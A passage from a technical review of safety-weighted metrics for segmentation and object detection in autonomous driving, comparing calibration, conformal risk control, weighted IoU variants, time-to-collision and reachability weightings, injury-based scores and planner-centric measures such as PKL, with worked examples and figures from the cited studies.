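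Calibration corrects such errors by adjusting the probabilities until they match observed frequencies. It can leave a subtler error, which *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) calls grouping loss. For example, 10% of the pixels given a 10% probability of being a person may be people, but the rate may be 2% among those that look like lamp posts and 30% among those that look like people in shadow. Because both groups have the same score, no single threshold treats both correctly.

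Calibration can also change the mask. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) therefore develops methods that correct the probabilities but keep the most likely class of every pixel. This preserves an argmax mask, but a mask from a rule that weights errors by their consequences can still change. For example, suppose a correction lowers the probability of "person" from 12% to 8% and "road" remains the most likely class. A rule that labels a pixel "person" at 10% or above would then change its label from "person" to "road".

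Another approach avoids both the cost ratio and the reliance on correct probabilities. In conformal risk control, the developer fixes a tolerable miss rate α and finds the threshold that achieves it on n labelled images set aside for the purpose. Following the procedure in *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025), one takes the highest threshold for which

[Σ_i m(i) + 1] / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where m(i) is the share of the person pixels in image i that the mask misses at that threshold. The expected share of missed pixels in a new image is then at most α, however good or bad the network is, provided new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The added 1 guards against luck in a small sample. Even if the network misses nothing, a limit of 1% needs at least 99 labelled images, and a limit of 0.1% needs 999.

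This guarantee may not protect distant pedestrians. In the two-pedestrian image, the distant one accounts for 1.5% of the person pixels. If every image were like this, a 5% limit would allow a mask that always missed the distant pedestrian. For boxes, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the choice of what to calibrate also determines whether a guarantee covers objects the detector never finds. Safe margins around reported boxes, for example, do not protect a person the detector missed.

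Limiting the miss rate also doesn't limit the number of false alarms. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) builds the miss rate limit into training, which reduced the false positive rate for polyps in colonoscopy images by 23 to 42% on average, depending on the limit. In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) limit false positives instead. Their method, also tested on polyps, shrinks a mask until the share of false positives in it stays below a chosen limit with high probability. In a street scene, the natural class to shrink would be "road", because a pixel wrongly labelled "road" can belong to a person.

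### Clusters, locations and people within reach

A tester who receives only the finished mask can no longer change the decision rule, but can still weight the errors. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, start from the physical size of an error. In their example camera, one pixel covers a little under a centimetre at a distance of 50 metres, so a single wrong pixel there is harmless, while several hundred together could be a person. They propose three steps:

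1. Discard errors outside a critical region of the image, such as the area ahead of the car.
2. Discard errors on the edge of an object if the wrong label is the class on the other side of that edge. This assumes that the planner keeps a safety margin around objects.
3. Slide a square window over the remaining errors and call the image unsafe if they are too dense anywhere.

For a window of k by k pixels, the image is unsafe if

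(largest number of wrong pixels in any window) / k² ≥ α

for any k from a chosen minimum upwards, where α is here the density limit. Checking the smallest window isn't enough. Errors can fill a quarter of the worst 2-by-2 window but four ninths of the worst 3-by-3 window. To avoid trying every size, the method works downwards from an upper bound. With 10,000 errors in the image and a limit of 0.5, no window with sides of 142 pixels or more can exceed the limit. If the worst window of 141 pixels then contains only 1,000 errors, the method can jump straight to windows of 44.

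In their test on Cityscapes, Cheng, Knoll and Liao used a minimum window of 20 pixels and a density limit of 0.5. Of their two example images, one had a pixel accuracy of about 0.86 and was unsafe by their criterion, and the other had about 0.84 and was safe. These selected images show that pixel accuracy and the safety criterion can rank images differently, but not how often they do.

With the same settings, the method also gets the two-pedestrian image right. The missing pedestrian leaves a solid block of errors, dense enough to make the image unsafe if it lies in the critical region. The two-pixel trim leaves only a thin line of errors, which fills at most about a tenth of a window. But if the missed person is narrow, the image can still pass as safe. After the edge step, a missed person 11 pixels wide leaves a strip of errors 9 pixels wide, which fills only 45% of a 20-pixel window. Cheng,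 Knoll and Liao suggest elongated windows for thin objects such as pedestrians.

In *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021) count people instead of error pixels. They ask whether the car could reach each overlooked person while braking, and how much of a person the mask must cover for that person to count as found.

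Coverage is awkward to measure when two adults share one patch of "person". If the patch covers both exactly and they are equally large, each has an IoU of only 0.5 with it. Brüggemann and colleagues use a "fair" IoU that removes the other people from the calculation. For a person T, with P the predicted patch that touches T and O the area of all other people,

fair IoU = |T ∩ P| / |(T ∪ P) without (P ∩ O)|.

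Each of the two adults now scores 1. The authors applied this scoring to 50 computer-generated street images with 893 pedestrians, using a network that was then among the best on Cityscapes. They drew three nested zones, 12.5, 25 and 50 metres long, in front of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h. The 25-metre zone corresponds to normal braking.

| People who count as missed if their fair IoU is | Everywhere (893 people) | 50 m zone (305) | 25 m zone (95) | 12.5 m zone (32) |
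|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 244 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| at most 0.1 | 430 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| at most 0.5 | 659 | 125 | 12 | 3 |
| at most 0.9 | 868 | 280 | 71 | 15 |

The network completely missed 27% of all people, but only 5% of those in the 50-metre zone. Most of the people it missed were far away or off to the side. A benchmark that pooled all 893 people would mainly measure how well a network finds people the car could not hit soon.

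The coverage threshold has just as large an effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increases the number of people missed in the 50-metre zone from 15 to 125. Neither figure is the true count, because the vehicle reacts at its own threshold. Brüggemann and colleagues note that software using the network's mask often filters it first, and a filter that deletes small patches would turn some partial detections into complete misses. Their counts also treat each image separately, so a person missed once is given the same weight as a person missed in many frames in a row.

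### Two weighted versions of IoU

Other researchers have kept IoU and put the weights inside it. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, multiply each wrong pixel i by a relevance weight w(i):

weighted IoU = TP / (TP + Σ_i w(i)),

where the sum runs over the false positive and false negative pixels of the class. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary IoU. Each weight combines five criteria:

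w(i) = (1/5) · Σ_n λ_n · ω_n(i),

where ω_n(i) is a value between 0 and 2 for criterion n and λ_n sets the importance of that criterion. The values rise with the number of people nearby, with the network's uncertainty, with how unusual the location is for the predicted class, with closeness to the car (expressed as time to collision) and with the cost of the confusion. The confusion costs come from estimates of what injuries of different severity cost in money. A person labelled as driveable surface is the most expensive case.

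On the Cityscapes validation set, the weights barely changed the mIoU, which was 80.35% with them and 80.23% without. On a small selection of unusual scenes, the weighted mIoU was 72.33% and the unweighted mIoU 74.12%. In one image, Breitenstein and colleagues relabelled part of a person as road. The altered mask had an mIoU of 60.67%, close to the average for a single image, and a weighted mIoU of 56.03%. This compares two scores for the altered mask rather than the weighted scores before and after the change, so some of the 4.6-point gap may have existed already.

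For the two-pedestrian image, the mask that misses a pedestrian gets a lower weighted IoU for people than the trimmed mask only if the missing pedestrian's pixels weigh at least 2.5 times as much as the trimmed outline. The closeness criterion makes this less likely, because it gives more weight to the trimmed pedestrian, who is nearer. The uncertainty criterion can also reduce the weight of the worst errors, because a person whom the network confidently labels "road" gets a lower weight than one it labels with less confidence. That makes sense for the paper's main purpose of finding images that a network has trouble with, but less sense for measuring danger.

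Safe mIoU takes its weights from a family tree of classes. Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues (2024), in *IDD-AW*, introduced it with a dataset of 5,000 street images from India in rain, fog, snow and low light. The dataset's 30 classes form a tree with four levels, in which trucks and buses are close relatives and pavements and motorcycles are distant ones. The distance d between two classes is half the number of steps between them in the tree, which gives 1 for truck and bus and 3 for pavement and motorcycle. For a class c,

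safe IoU of c = IoU of c − Σ_s [d(c, s) / 4] · |true c ∩ predicted s| / |true c ∪ predicted c|.

If c belongs to a chosen set of important classes, s runs over all other classes. Otherwise, s runs only over the important classes, so the penalty applies when, for example, the network labels sky as a car. Safe mIoU is the mean over classes.

For one strong network, mIoU was 64%. Safe mIoU was 60% with only road users as important classes and 51% with roadside objects included. In the second version, the score for "person" fell from 76 to 64 and the score for "bicycle" from 5 to −22. The drop alone is weak evidence of danger, because the formula only subtracts and any imperfect mask must lose points. A change in how networks rank would be more informative.

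*ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (Shaik, Nagar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team with the best mIoU, 68.54%, came second on Safe mIoU with 63.52%. The winning team had an mIoU of 68.32% and a Safe mIoU of 64.73%. The organisers conclude that a higher mIoU does not guarantee a safer network. However, the two measures ranked the eight entries, which include two baselines from the organisers, in the same order except that three neighbouring pairs swapped places. The mIoU scores in each pair were less than 0.3 points apart, and differences that small can arise between training runs of the same network.

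The formula helps explain why the two scores agree so closely. The heaviest penalty is at most four times the lightest, compared with a factor of 1,000 in Chan and colleagues' altruistic matrix. The penalty also grows with the number of pixels, just as IoU loss does. In the two-pedestrian image, the mask that misses the distant pedestrian still has a higher safe IoU for people (at least 0.97) than the trimmed mask (at most 0.96). The tree also groups classes by what they are rather than by how dangerous it is to confuse them. Its distances are symmetrical, so labelling a person as road counts as the same size of error as labelling road as a person.

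### Counting one dangerous confusion

A simpler method is to report a single confusion as a separate number. Calim, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation*, which concerns guidance for blind pedestrians, where the dangerous error is labelling road as pavement. The first author is blind, and this experience informed the choice of classes and errors. The team collected 2,752 labelled images from chest height, trained several networks small enough for a phone and measured how often each mistook road for pavement.

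The network with the highest mIoU, 0.715, had a road-as-pavement error rate of 0.097. Another network had a lower mIoU, 0.690, but also a lower error rate, 0.079. Someone choosing by mIoU would have picked the first network, even though it would have sent users into the road more often if they had relied on its mask alone.

Two versions of the same design provide an even closer comparison. Both had two extra stages of training, one with synthetic images and one with real images that another network had labelled, but in opposite order. Their mIoU scores were 0.715 and 0.714, a difference well within the variation between training runs, but their error rates were 0.097 and 0.084. Training with the synthetic images first gave the lower error rate for all five pretraining datasets, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

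However, a network's score for one kind of error can easily improve without the network becoming more useful. A network that never predicted pavement would have an error rate of zero but be useless. Similarly, some networks in the study that had not trained on the chest-height images had error rates below the baseline, but their mIoU had dropped from 0.68 to about 0.55. Calim and colleagues did not count this as a gain in safety. They also describe all their safety scores as proxies, because no blind user has yet walked with the system.

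### Are the weights arbitrary?

Anyone who proposes weights must justify them, and published values vary widely. For a car at 50 km/h, Brüggemann and colleagues set the normal braking distance at 25 metres. A later paper from the same group uses 46.5 metres, and Breitenstein and colleagues count errors as critical up to 60 metres. There is also no accepted table of weights for confusing one class with another. An organiser could choose weights that happen to favour a particular network, while mIoU at least applies the same rule to everyone.

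Chan and colleagues' point about argmax answers part of this objection. Argmax already weights all confusions equally, and few people would defend that choice if asked directly. The group then asked 520 people how serious various confusions in street scenes were, and collected 5,045 answers (*What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022). The scale ran from 1, as bad as confusing a car with a bus, to one million. Each participant judged either as a passenger of the self-driving car or as someone outside it. The researchers averaged the answers into cost matrices and applied them to one network on Cityscapes. They counted a person as found if the mask covered more than half of that person's pixels.

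| Costs set by | Person precision | People missed within braking distance at 50 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Passengers" | 85.0% | 534 | 77 |
| "Outsiders" | 86.2% | 607 | 82 |
| Women | 86.0% | 599 | 81 |
| Men | 85.6% | 550 | 79 |
| Nobody (equal costs) | 88.2% | 745 | 90 |

The masks looked almost identical. Equal costs gave by far the best mIoU, 90.0% against 81.6% for the average of all participants, but missed the most people. This is the clearest case in this literature of a better pixel score coming with a higher count of endangered people.

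It also shows that the exact weights mattered less than using unequal weights at all. The participants disagreed strongly. "Outsiders" rated a person labelled as driveable surface about 320,000 times as serious as the car-and-bus confusion, and "passengers" about 55,000 times. Yet the number of missed people differed by at most 73 between any two groups' weights, while argmax, which treats all errors as equally serious, missed at least 138 more people than any group's weights did. Any of the four matrices would have helped a developer miss fewer people than argmax, but would have lowered precision by two to three points.

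The survey doesn't show which matrix is right. "Outsiders" gave more weight to overlooking people than "passengers" did, but using their matrix led to more people being missed. This happened because they also gave more weight to false alarms, and only the ratios between the weights affect the result. Participants could hardly have foreseen that. Many found the task difficult, and Chan and colleagues recommend neither using nor rejecting the matrices. They suggest that future surveys show participants maps of who would be overlooked as a result of their answers.

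Benchmark organisers could also publish the ranking under several sets of weights instead of settling on one, as the competition did with mIoU and two versions of Safe mIoU. The winning team led on both versions of Safe mIoU, so the choice between them did not affect first place. When the ranking does change, readers can see which assumption changed it.

Some of the numbers are also less arbitrary than others. Physics determines how far a car travels before it stops, but how many false alarms are worth one missed person is a value judgement that no measurement will settle. Brüggemann and colleagues describe their zones as placeholders, to be replaced once someone has established which areas a braking car can reach.

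## Weighting missed people by how soon they could be hit

For a person standing in the car's lane, basic physics determines which misses matter. A car that travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes with constant deceleration a needs

stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2a).

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 s and hard braking of 7 m/s², needs 6.9 + 13.8 = 20.7 m to stop. If the person is 45 m ahead, the car can travel another 24.3 m, or 1.75 s, before a collision becomes unavoidable. A camera running at 12 frames per second records about 21 frames in that time. The detector could miss the person in the first 20 and the car would still stop in time, but those frames would count as 20 misses in ordinary recall.

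Two standard quantities describe how urgent the situation is. If R is the distance to the person and Δv the speed at which the gap closes,

time-to-collision (TTC) = R / Δv,

required deceleration = Δv² / [2 · (R − Δv · t)].

| Time the person goes unseen | Distance left | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45.0 m | 3.2 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 31.1 m | 2.2 s | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 24.2 m | 1.7 s | 5.6 m/s² |
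| 1.75 s | 20.7 m | 1.5 s | 7.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | 17.2 m | 1.2 s | 9.4 m/s² |

If the car fails to detect the person for the first second, it only has to brake harder. In the last row, it would have to brake harder than it can, and it hits the person at 25 km/h. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reviews many measures of this kind, which traffic researchers developed to rate dangerous situations. Several groups have since used them to weight detector errors.

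### A distance within which nobody is missed

The simplest proposal uses distance alone. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, in *From Evaluation to Verification* (2021), choose a minimum IoU δ and report

dIoU(δ) = the largest distance d at which every pedestrian up to d has an IoU of at least δ.

They tested a segmentation network on 486 CARLA simulator images containing 1,196 pedestrians. Its mIoU was only 53.9%, but no pedestrian within 33 m had an IoU below 0.5, and none within 54 m had one below 0.15. Under the braking assumptions above, a car travelling at 66 km/h can stop within 33 m, and one travelling at 87 km/h can stop within 54 m. Developers can therefore compare this distance-based score with a speed limit, which they can't do with mIoU.

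The score is a minimum, so a single pedestrian determines it. One outlier at about 52 m turned out to be an error in matching labels to people, not a miss. Even if all 1,196 pedestrians had been within range, finding no misses would not rule out a true miss rate of 0.25%. All the images showed one simulated town in daylight. The score also leaves out speed and direction.

### Everywhere a person could be

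Time to collision (TTC) includes speed and direction but usually assumes that neither changes. The TTC is therefore infinite for a pedestrian walking along the pavement two metres from the car's path. Yet at 1.4 m/s this person could turn and reach the path in 1.43 s, just before a car 20.7 m away arrives at 1.49 s.

Reachable sets cover this case. A road user's reachable set at time τ contains every position that the person or vehicle could occupy by then, however unlikely, within assumed limits on movement. The reachability-based TTC is the earliest time at which two sets overlap:

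TTC_R = min { τ : R_car(τ) ∩ R_person(τ) ≠ ∅ }.

*Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2022) applied this weighting to street recordings from the Argoverse dataset. Two networks with comparable scores on ordinary metrics differed significantly in the number of critical scenarios. Some dangerous misses remained even after a tracker had processed the detections.

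Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, measured how common critical pedestrians are in the front-camera images of the nuScenes validation set. They set the limits for "critical" at 1.7 s, roughly the braking time from 30 mph, and 20 m.

| Zone | Share of pedestrians | Recall of RetinaNet | Recall of FCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
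| Critical (within 20 m, TTC_R below 1.7 s) | 2.1% | 88.1% | 91.8% |
| Potentially critical (others within 20 m) | 14.8% | 79.0% | 87.9% |
| Not critical | 83.1% | 44.1% | 64.9% |

Recall over all pedestrians would mostly reflect the bottom row. The group then retrained both detectors so that errors on critical pedestrians counted for more. Recall in the critical zone rose to 90.6% for RetinaNet and 95.0% for FCOS, while AP fell slightly, from 0.441 to 0.440 for RetinaNet and from 0.476 to 0.474 for FCOS. A developer choosing by AP would have rejected both retrained detectors. But the critical zone held only 159 pedestrians, so the gains amount to about four fewer misses for one detector and five for the other.

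When a car moves slowly, its reachable set is small, so the method can assign a long TTC_R even to a pedestrian right beside it. Lyssenko and colleagues therefore added distance to their training weights. For FCOS, weights based on distance alone produced the same recall in the critical zone.

Their reachable sets also treat the car and the pedestrian as moving independently. *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation* (2022) derives danger zones from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that accounts for how each road user can respond to the other. This is closer to real traffic but needs more computation.

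### Graded weights for distance, path and time

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, replace the division into critical and harmless objects with a weight between 0 and 1. It depends on an object's current distance, on how close it will pass if nobody changes speed or direction, and on the time until then. Each quantity x becomes a score that falls to zero at a chosen limit Z:

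k(x) = max(0, 1 − x² / Z²).

The three scores combine into the object's weight,

κ = 1 − (1 − k_distance) · (1 − k_passing distance) · (1 − k_time).

Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all real objects. Precision is weighted in the same way, so a false detection in the car's path lowers it more than one far to the side. The two together give a "critical average precision".

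The weights depend heavily on the chosen limits. With limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 s, one of the paper's own settings, the pedestrian standing in the lane 45 m ahead has a weight of 1. Another pedestrian at the same distance but three metres to the side, on the pavement, has a weight of 0.996, so the two count almost equally in the score. With limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 s, the second pedestrian's weight falls to 0.64.

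The recall formula also has a loophole, because its numerator uses the detector's estimated positions and speeds while its denominator uses the true ones. A detector can make up for missed objects by underestimating the distance to those it finds, although this lowers its weighted precision.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors on nuScenes by critical AP, counting cars only, under 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations when a match required centres within 0.5 m, and in 1,425 when centres could be up to 4 m apart. However, the leading detectors were so close that small changes could reorder them. In one example, the detector with the highest AP (0.837) had a critical AP of 0.877, while the runner-up (0.835) had 0.881. Each object has a graded weight, so the study gives no single figure for the share of errors that were critical.

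### Adding injury and delay

A collision at walking pace and one at 50 km/h can have the same TTC. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a method first presented in 2020, therefore include the likely injury. They start from ordinary measures of detection and tracking quality and predict where everyone will be over slightly more than the car's braking time. A missed object counts as safety-critical if it comes closer than the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for keeping clear of other road users. The worst such miss in a frame multiplies the frame's score by

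- 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect,
- 0.75 if it would risk minor injuries,
- 0.5 if it would risk serious injuries,
- 0 if it would probably kill someone.

A second factor penalises late detection. It falls from 1 at a delay of 0.1 s to 0 when the delay reaches the car's braking time.

In one adapted frame from KITTI, a German dataset of street recordings, a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms. Two of the four missed objects were safety-critical, and because one of those was a cyclist, the safety score fell to 0. Across the KITTI recordings, the metric also ranked two well-known detectors in the opposite order from mAP. Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

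The successor method adds a statistical model of injury and the detection of lanes. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply each missed object's criticality by the severity of the collision. For pedestrians, severity comes from a model fitted to real accidents:

P(killed or seriously injured) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = −2.9893 + 0.0013 · V² + 0.0286 · A,

where V is the car's speed in km/h and A the pedestrian's age. For a 40-year-old struck at 50 km/h, the probability is 80%. At 25 km/h, the impact speed in the example where the detector found the person a quarter of a second too late, it is 26%. The formula makes the cost of a delay concrete, but as a weight it has an awkward consequence. Because the probability rises with age, missing an eight-year-old at 50 km/h has a severity of 0.50, and missing a 40-year-old has one of 0.64.

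The criticality rule for pedestrians is a bigger problem. It gives full weight to a pedestrian inside a circle whose radius is the distance they would walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 m. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.4 s, less than the reaction time in the stopping-distance example. The radius depends only on the pedestrian's speed, so it is zero for someone standing still in the road.

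For the combined score, EPSM gives the worse of the object and lane scores more influence:

S = 1 − { [(1 − S_object)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵] / 2 }^(1/5).

An object score of 0.2 and a perfect lane score give 0.30, while a simple average would give 0.60. Adjustments then lower S if a missed object is inside a wrongly detected lane, and raise it slightly if the lane is detected correctly and the missed object is in the next lane.

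The team tested EPSM on 159 simulated accident scenarios from the DeepAccident dataset, using statistical imitations of detectors. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.974 for objects, but the mean safety score was 0.552. Lanes account for much of the gap, since the mean safety score was 0.697 for objects alone and 0.542 for lanes. In one scenario, as an undetected car approached on a collision course, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

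### Errors measured in braking

Scores between 0 and 1 have no physical meaning, so nobody can compare them with what real brakes can do. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) instead expresses each error as the braking it would require, with separate measures for misses and false alarms.

For a missed object, the Maximum Deceleration Rate is the highest required deceleration at any moment of the miss. The calculation is like the one in the stopping-distance example, except that the object may itself speed up or slow down. If the detector misses the pedestrian for 1.5 s, the result is 5.6 m/s² with the earlier reaction time. For a phantom object,

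False Speed Reduction = duration of the false alarm × average required deceleration.

In one nuScenes recording, a phantom vehicle persisted for 19 s about 20 m ahead of the car. Responding to it never required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², which is mild, but its False Speed Reduction was 7.2 m/s (26 km/h).

How long phantoms last can change which detector looks better. For cars on nuScenes, AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, 36,239 against 40,172. But its phantoms lasted longer and required more braking, with a total speed reduction of 60,242 m/s against CenterPoint's 39,955 m/s. On Argoverse 2, another set of street recordings, the two systems ranked in the opposite order.

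Between 65 and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds, depending on the system, dataset and type of error. Among missed cars on nuScenes, 21 to 24% were critical, meaning they required at least 4 m/s². That share is an upper bound, because about 90% of the critical cars were not in the vehicle's path. Excluding those leaves roughly 2% of all missed cars.

So many irrelevant cars were scored because the reachable sets used to select errors are wide. The method assumes each vehicle can accelerate sideways at up to 2 m/s², so after three seconds its set extends almost 10 m to either side, and two cars nearly 20 m apart can count as a possible collision. This test kept 98% of the misses. A stricter test, which moves each vehicle along one predicted path, kept only 2% but can overlook a collision that begins with a change of direction.

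Open-loop testing causes another distortion because the recorded car never slows down for a phantom, so the sum keeps growing. The worst event on nuScenes reached 200 m/s (720 km/h). The study also covers only cars and trucks.

### Pedestrians who change direction

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such rules identify critical pedestrians. The researchers labelled the objects in 161,744 simulated frames from DeepAccident as critical or not and compared each rule's output with the labels.

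| Rule | Share of critical pedestrians found | Share of flagged pedestrians who were critical |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 3% | 99% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 28% | 61% |
| Time-to-accident | 97% | 9% |
| New rule for vulnerable road users | 45% | 96% |

Time-to-accident flagged nearly everyone, so its 9% is also roughly the share of all pedestrians labeled critical. TTC found almost none of the critical pedestrians, because it excludes anyone whose current path does not meet the car's.

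The new rule assumes that a pedestrian can walk at 2.8 m/s in any direction, though not as far backwards, and checks whether the area the pedestrian could reach overlaps the area the car could reach. It also flags every pedestrian on the road ahead within twice the braking distance. This is much more sensible than the 5 to 6 m circle in EPSM, from the same group, but the rule still missed more than half of the critical pedestrians.

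These percentages measure agreement with labels derived from other rules, not with actual danger. No standard definition of a critical object exists, so the team created the labels by combining existing metrics with its own reachability analysis, which also assumes that pedestrians can move in any direction. A rule that makes the same assumption naturally agrees with these labels better than TTC does. The same caution applies to the study's best result. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) found 94% of critical objects of all types, with 93% precision, but it was trained on these labels, and the team chose its decision threshold on the test data.

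### Fixed thresholds and distant people

Every proposal needs a boundary between urgent and harmless, and a fixed one suits only some conditions. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the TTC at the last moment when braking still prevents a collision:

last-moment TTC = t + v / (2a).

For the car in the example, this is 1.5 s. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it is 2.2 s, and at 100 km/h on a dry road it is 2.5 s. A limit of 1.7 s would classify some people in the last two cases as non-critical even though the car could no longer stop for them. Scores that calculate the braking distance or the required deceleration account for speed, and Volk and colleagues also adjust for weather.

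A score between 0.4 and 0.6 counts as "good" under the 2020 metric but "bad" under EPSM, even though both ratings have the same description of the risk, "low probability of minor injuries".

A more serious risk is that a detector can score well on these metrics while missing distant people. In a simulated rural scene, the detector RRC had a recall of 14%, yet it scored 0.79, or "very good", on Volk and colleagues' metric because the object it hardly ever detected was far away. The pedestrian 45 m ahead would likewise fall outside the 20 m zone. Ignoring that miss is reasonable if the detector finds the person within the next 1.75 s, and the higher recall at close range on nuScenes suggests that it usually does.

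Misses are dangerous when they persist. Misses in successive frames are not independent, since whatever hides a person in one frame often hides them in the next. If they were independent, and FCOS had a 65% chance of finding a distant pedestrian in each frame, the chance of missing the person 21 times in a row would be less than one in a billion. Kaul and colleagues show a car almost directly ahead that a detector missed for about 16 s. A score that treats frames separately counts the early part of such a miss as a series of harmless errors. Maximum Deceleration Rate handles it better by scoring the whole miss by its worst moment.

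### Checks against what the vehicle does

None of these studies tested whether its score predicts collisions when a car relies on the detector's output to drive. The accidents in DeepAccident don't test this either, because they were scripted in the simulator and would have happened whatever EPSM's imitation detectors reported.

The object criticality model has been partly tested. In *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), Ceccarelli and Montecchi acknowledge little evidence that such weights make driving safer. They fed the output of two detectors on ten nuScenes sequences to a planner and measured how far its plans strayed from those based on the true objects. Removing objects with low criticality cut the median deviation for one detector from 22.7 to 9.0 but hardly changed the mean for the other. They had chosen the cut-off that worked best on those ten sequences, so some improvement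 was to be expected.

The opposite change matters more for missed people. When the planner also received every highly critical object, regardless of the detector's confidence, the mean deviation for the first detector rose from 79.0 to 81.4, because many of these objects did not exist. In one scene, however, the change restored a bus that the detector had reported with too little confidence, and the new plan accounted for it. The mean deviation thus rose even though at least one plan became safer, and deviation from the ideal plan does not measure whether the car would hit anything.

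## Scoring perception by what a planner would do with it

Weights based on distance or time to collision are assumptions about which errors a planner would react to. Planner-centric metrics replace these assumptions with a test on an actual planner:

1. Give the planner the true objects in a scene and record its plan.
2. Give the same planner the objects the detector reported, with the car at the same position and speed.
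3. Measure how far the two plans differ.

The car is travelling at 50 km/h with a pedestrian standing in its lane 45 m ahead. A planner given the true objects might start braking at 2.5 m/s² after half a second. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the planner holds the car's speed, and after three seconds the two planned positions are 7.8 m apart. If the missed pedestrian is behind the car, the plans are the same and the difference is zero, so comparing plans distinguishes the two misses without anyone having to define a critical zone.

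### The planning KL-divergence

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced the best-known metric of this kind, the planning KL-divergence (PKL). Their planner outputs a map of probabilities for each of several future moments, showing where the car is likely to be. PKL compares these maps using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

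D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_x P(x) · log [P(x) / Q(x)],

PKL = Σ_Δ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | true objects) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | detected objects) ),

where x_{t+Δ} is the car's position Δ seconds after the moment t. A perfect detector has a PKL of 0, and higher values are worse.

Suppose the map for one future moment has only two cells, "short of the pedestrian" and "past the pedestrian". If the probabilities are 90% and 10% with the true objects but 10% and 90% with the detected ones, the divergence is 0.9 · log 9 − 0.1 · log 9, or 1.76. If they are 99% and 1% with the true objects and 97% and 3% with the detected ones, it is only 0.01.

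The planner is a neural network trained to imitate drivers. Its input is a grid of 0.3 m cells, from 17 m behind the car to 60 m ahead, showing walkways, pedestrian crossings, car parks and the objects detected over the last two seconds. It predicts the car's position in quarter-second steps for about four seconds. Philion and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million trajectories from nuScenes, using every labelled moving car, not just the one carrying the cameras. Including the other cars reduced the average position error from 1.47 to 1.27 m. To keep the calculation manageable, they assumed that other road users do not react to the car during those few seconds.

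PKL depends on an object's distance and speed, although neither appears in its formula. When the team deleted five vehicles from each scene, PKL got worse if the deleted vehicles were close or fast. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with the accuracy of matched boxes, stayed roughly the same. The team also inserted a false object at each point of a grid in turn, and PKL worsened most when the object was on the car's likely path. Errors in heading affected PKL more than NDS, which makes sense because a vehicle's heading indicates where it will go next.

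To compare PKL with human judgement, the team recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers compared two-second animations of the same scene with different detection errors and chose the set of errors they thought more dangerous. The artificial errors were small shifts in position, size and heading, a 5% chance of missing each object, and one false object per frame. The team used only pairs on which PKL and NDS disagreed. Over 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time. The paper does not give the number of respondents.

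This is good evidence that PKL is closer to human intuition than NDS when the two conflict, but it doesn't show how often they conflict or whether either predicts collisions. Some workers also seem to have misunderstood the task. One commented "Herbie runs into an object" (Herbie was the survey's name for the car), although the animations showed detection errors, not crashes.

### Weights from a planning cost

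Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, object that PKL relies on one neural planner. If the score gets worse, a tester can't tell whether the detector is at fault or the planner handles that kind of error badly. Ivanovic and Pavone therefore use a cost function, the quantity a planner tries to minimise, since many planners can minimise the same cost.

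Their cost is a weighted sum of terms such as distance from the lane centre, control effort and closeness to other road users. They choose the weights that make recorded human driving come out as nearly optimal. For each road user a, they then compute the sensitivity g_a, which is how much the cost changes when that road user's position shifts slightly. Any ordinary error measure can use these sensitivities as weights:

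planning-informed error = (1/N) · Σ_a f(g_a) · error(a),

where N is the number of road users and f is a chosen weighting rule.

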